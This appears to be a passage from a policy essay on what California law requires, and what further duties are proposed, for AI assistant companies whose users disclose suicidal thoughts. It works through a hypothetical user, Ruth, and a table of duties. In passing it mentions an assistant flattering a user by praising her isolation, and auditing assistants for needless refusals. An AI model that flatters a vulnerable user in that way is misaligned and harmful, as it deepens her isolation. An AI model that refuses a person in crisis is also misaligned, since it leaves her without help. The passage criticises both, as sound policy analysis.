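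A safe harbour would address the fear of lawsuits. Miers and Yeh use Section 230 as their model, but protection that broad would also cover a company whose crisis features were useless. Washington State's protection for crisis centres is a better model, because centres have to earn it. An AI company could earn similar protection for mistaken alerts and missed warnings by passing outside tests and correcting any faults the tests reveal. The protection shouldn't cover an assistant's flattery, which the company chose or failed to fix long before the crisis.

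The levy for crisis lines is the least developed of these ideas. In the earlier example of live transfers, the extra 988 contacts from an assistant with 100 million weekly users cost about $38 million a year, or 38 cents per user. The charge that some states add to phone bills is a precedent. Companies whose safeguards passed an outside test could pay less. The law would also have to stop governments from cutting their own funding as the levy took effect.

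### Ruth at three moments

Suppose Ruth lives in California, and a court accepts that her assistant counts as a companion chatbot. In March she uses it for spreadsheets and mentions she is sleeping badly. By July she talks to it most nights. Then one evening, while she is working on the holiday rota, the assistant asks what she meant about the autumn, and she says she has been thinking about suicide.

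The table divides the six tasks at each moment. "Law" marks what current law requires if the court is right about the companion label, and "Proposed" marks what no California law specifically requires yet.

| Task | Ordinary use | Heavy nightly reliance | Disclosed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing | Law: the company has a crisis protocol. Proposed: it tests for flattery before release | Proposed: the company tests months of use and lets Ruth set stopping points | Proposed: outside auditors check for refusals as well as harmful replies |
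| Spotting danger | Law: the company looks for expressions of suicidal thoughts | Law: her doctor takes reasonable care. Proposed: the company looks for signs spread over weeks | Law: the company recognises what she has said |
| Responding | Law: the assistant doesn't imply that it holds a health licence | Proposed: the assistant questions her isolation and suggests people she trusts | Law: the protocol prevents replies that encourage suicide. Proposed: the assistant stays in the conversation |
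| Handing off | Proposed: the company lets Ruth name a contact if she wants one | Proposed: the company offers a route to human help before any crisis | Law: the company refers her to a crisis service. Proposed: it offers a live transfer, and the crisis line takes over |
| Keeping records | Proposed: the company records changes to its model | Proposed: the company counts returning users and gives auditors limited access | Law from July 2027: the company reports its crisis referrals each year. Proposed: it reports serious incidents and missed cases |
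| Paying | Proposed: the company pays a levy towards crisis lines | Proposed: the government funds enough therapists to shorten the wait | Law: the company pays damages if Ruth proves that a violation injured her |

In March the company has the same duties to Ruth as to every other user. It doesn't need to watch her closely or keep a file on her sleep, and constant questions about her mood would annoy someone who wants help with a formula. Her doctor and the clinic have the main responsibility for her because they have accepted her as someone who needs treatment.

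By July, nearly all the company's duties in the table are only proposed, although the reasons for imposing them have grown stronger. The threshold for returning users suggested earlier could trigger these extra duties, which would still fall short of treatment. The assistant could ask the user what her sister had actually said, stop praising her for keeping away, and suggest ringing the clinic to ask about the wait. The company should also tell her in advance what would trigger an alert and who would see it, much as therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of therapy.

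A company's duties to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts shouldn't depend on how long that person has used the assistant, because a new user needs the same response as a long-standing one. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to such a disclosure, the favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. People disagreed about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. One respondent feared that if they went into hospital, nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

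The company should therefore offer Ruth a live transfer and let her refuse it. If she accepts, the crisis line takes over the assessment, and its own policy determines whether anyone can send help against her wishes. If she refuses, the assistant should keep talking with her, suggest other people she could call, and offer the transfer again. Her sister can help if Ruth agrees to involve her, but receiving an alert shouldn't give her sister a legal duty.

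All of this depends on the assistant asking what Ruth meant. A 988 counsellor would have had to ask, but California's law doesn't require an assistant to follow up a remark like hers. If the assistant doesn't ask, Ruth gets her rota and the company has no reason to think anything unusual happened.
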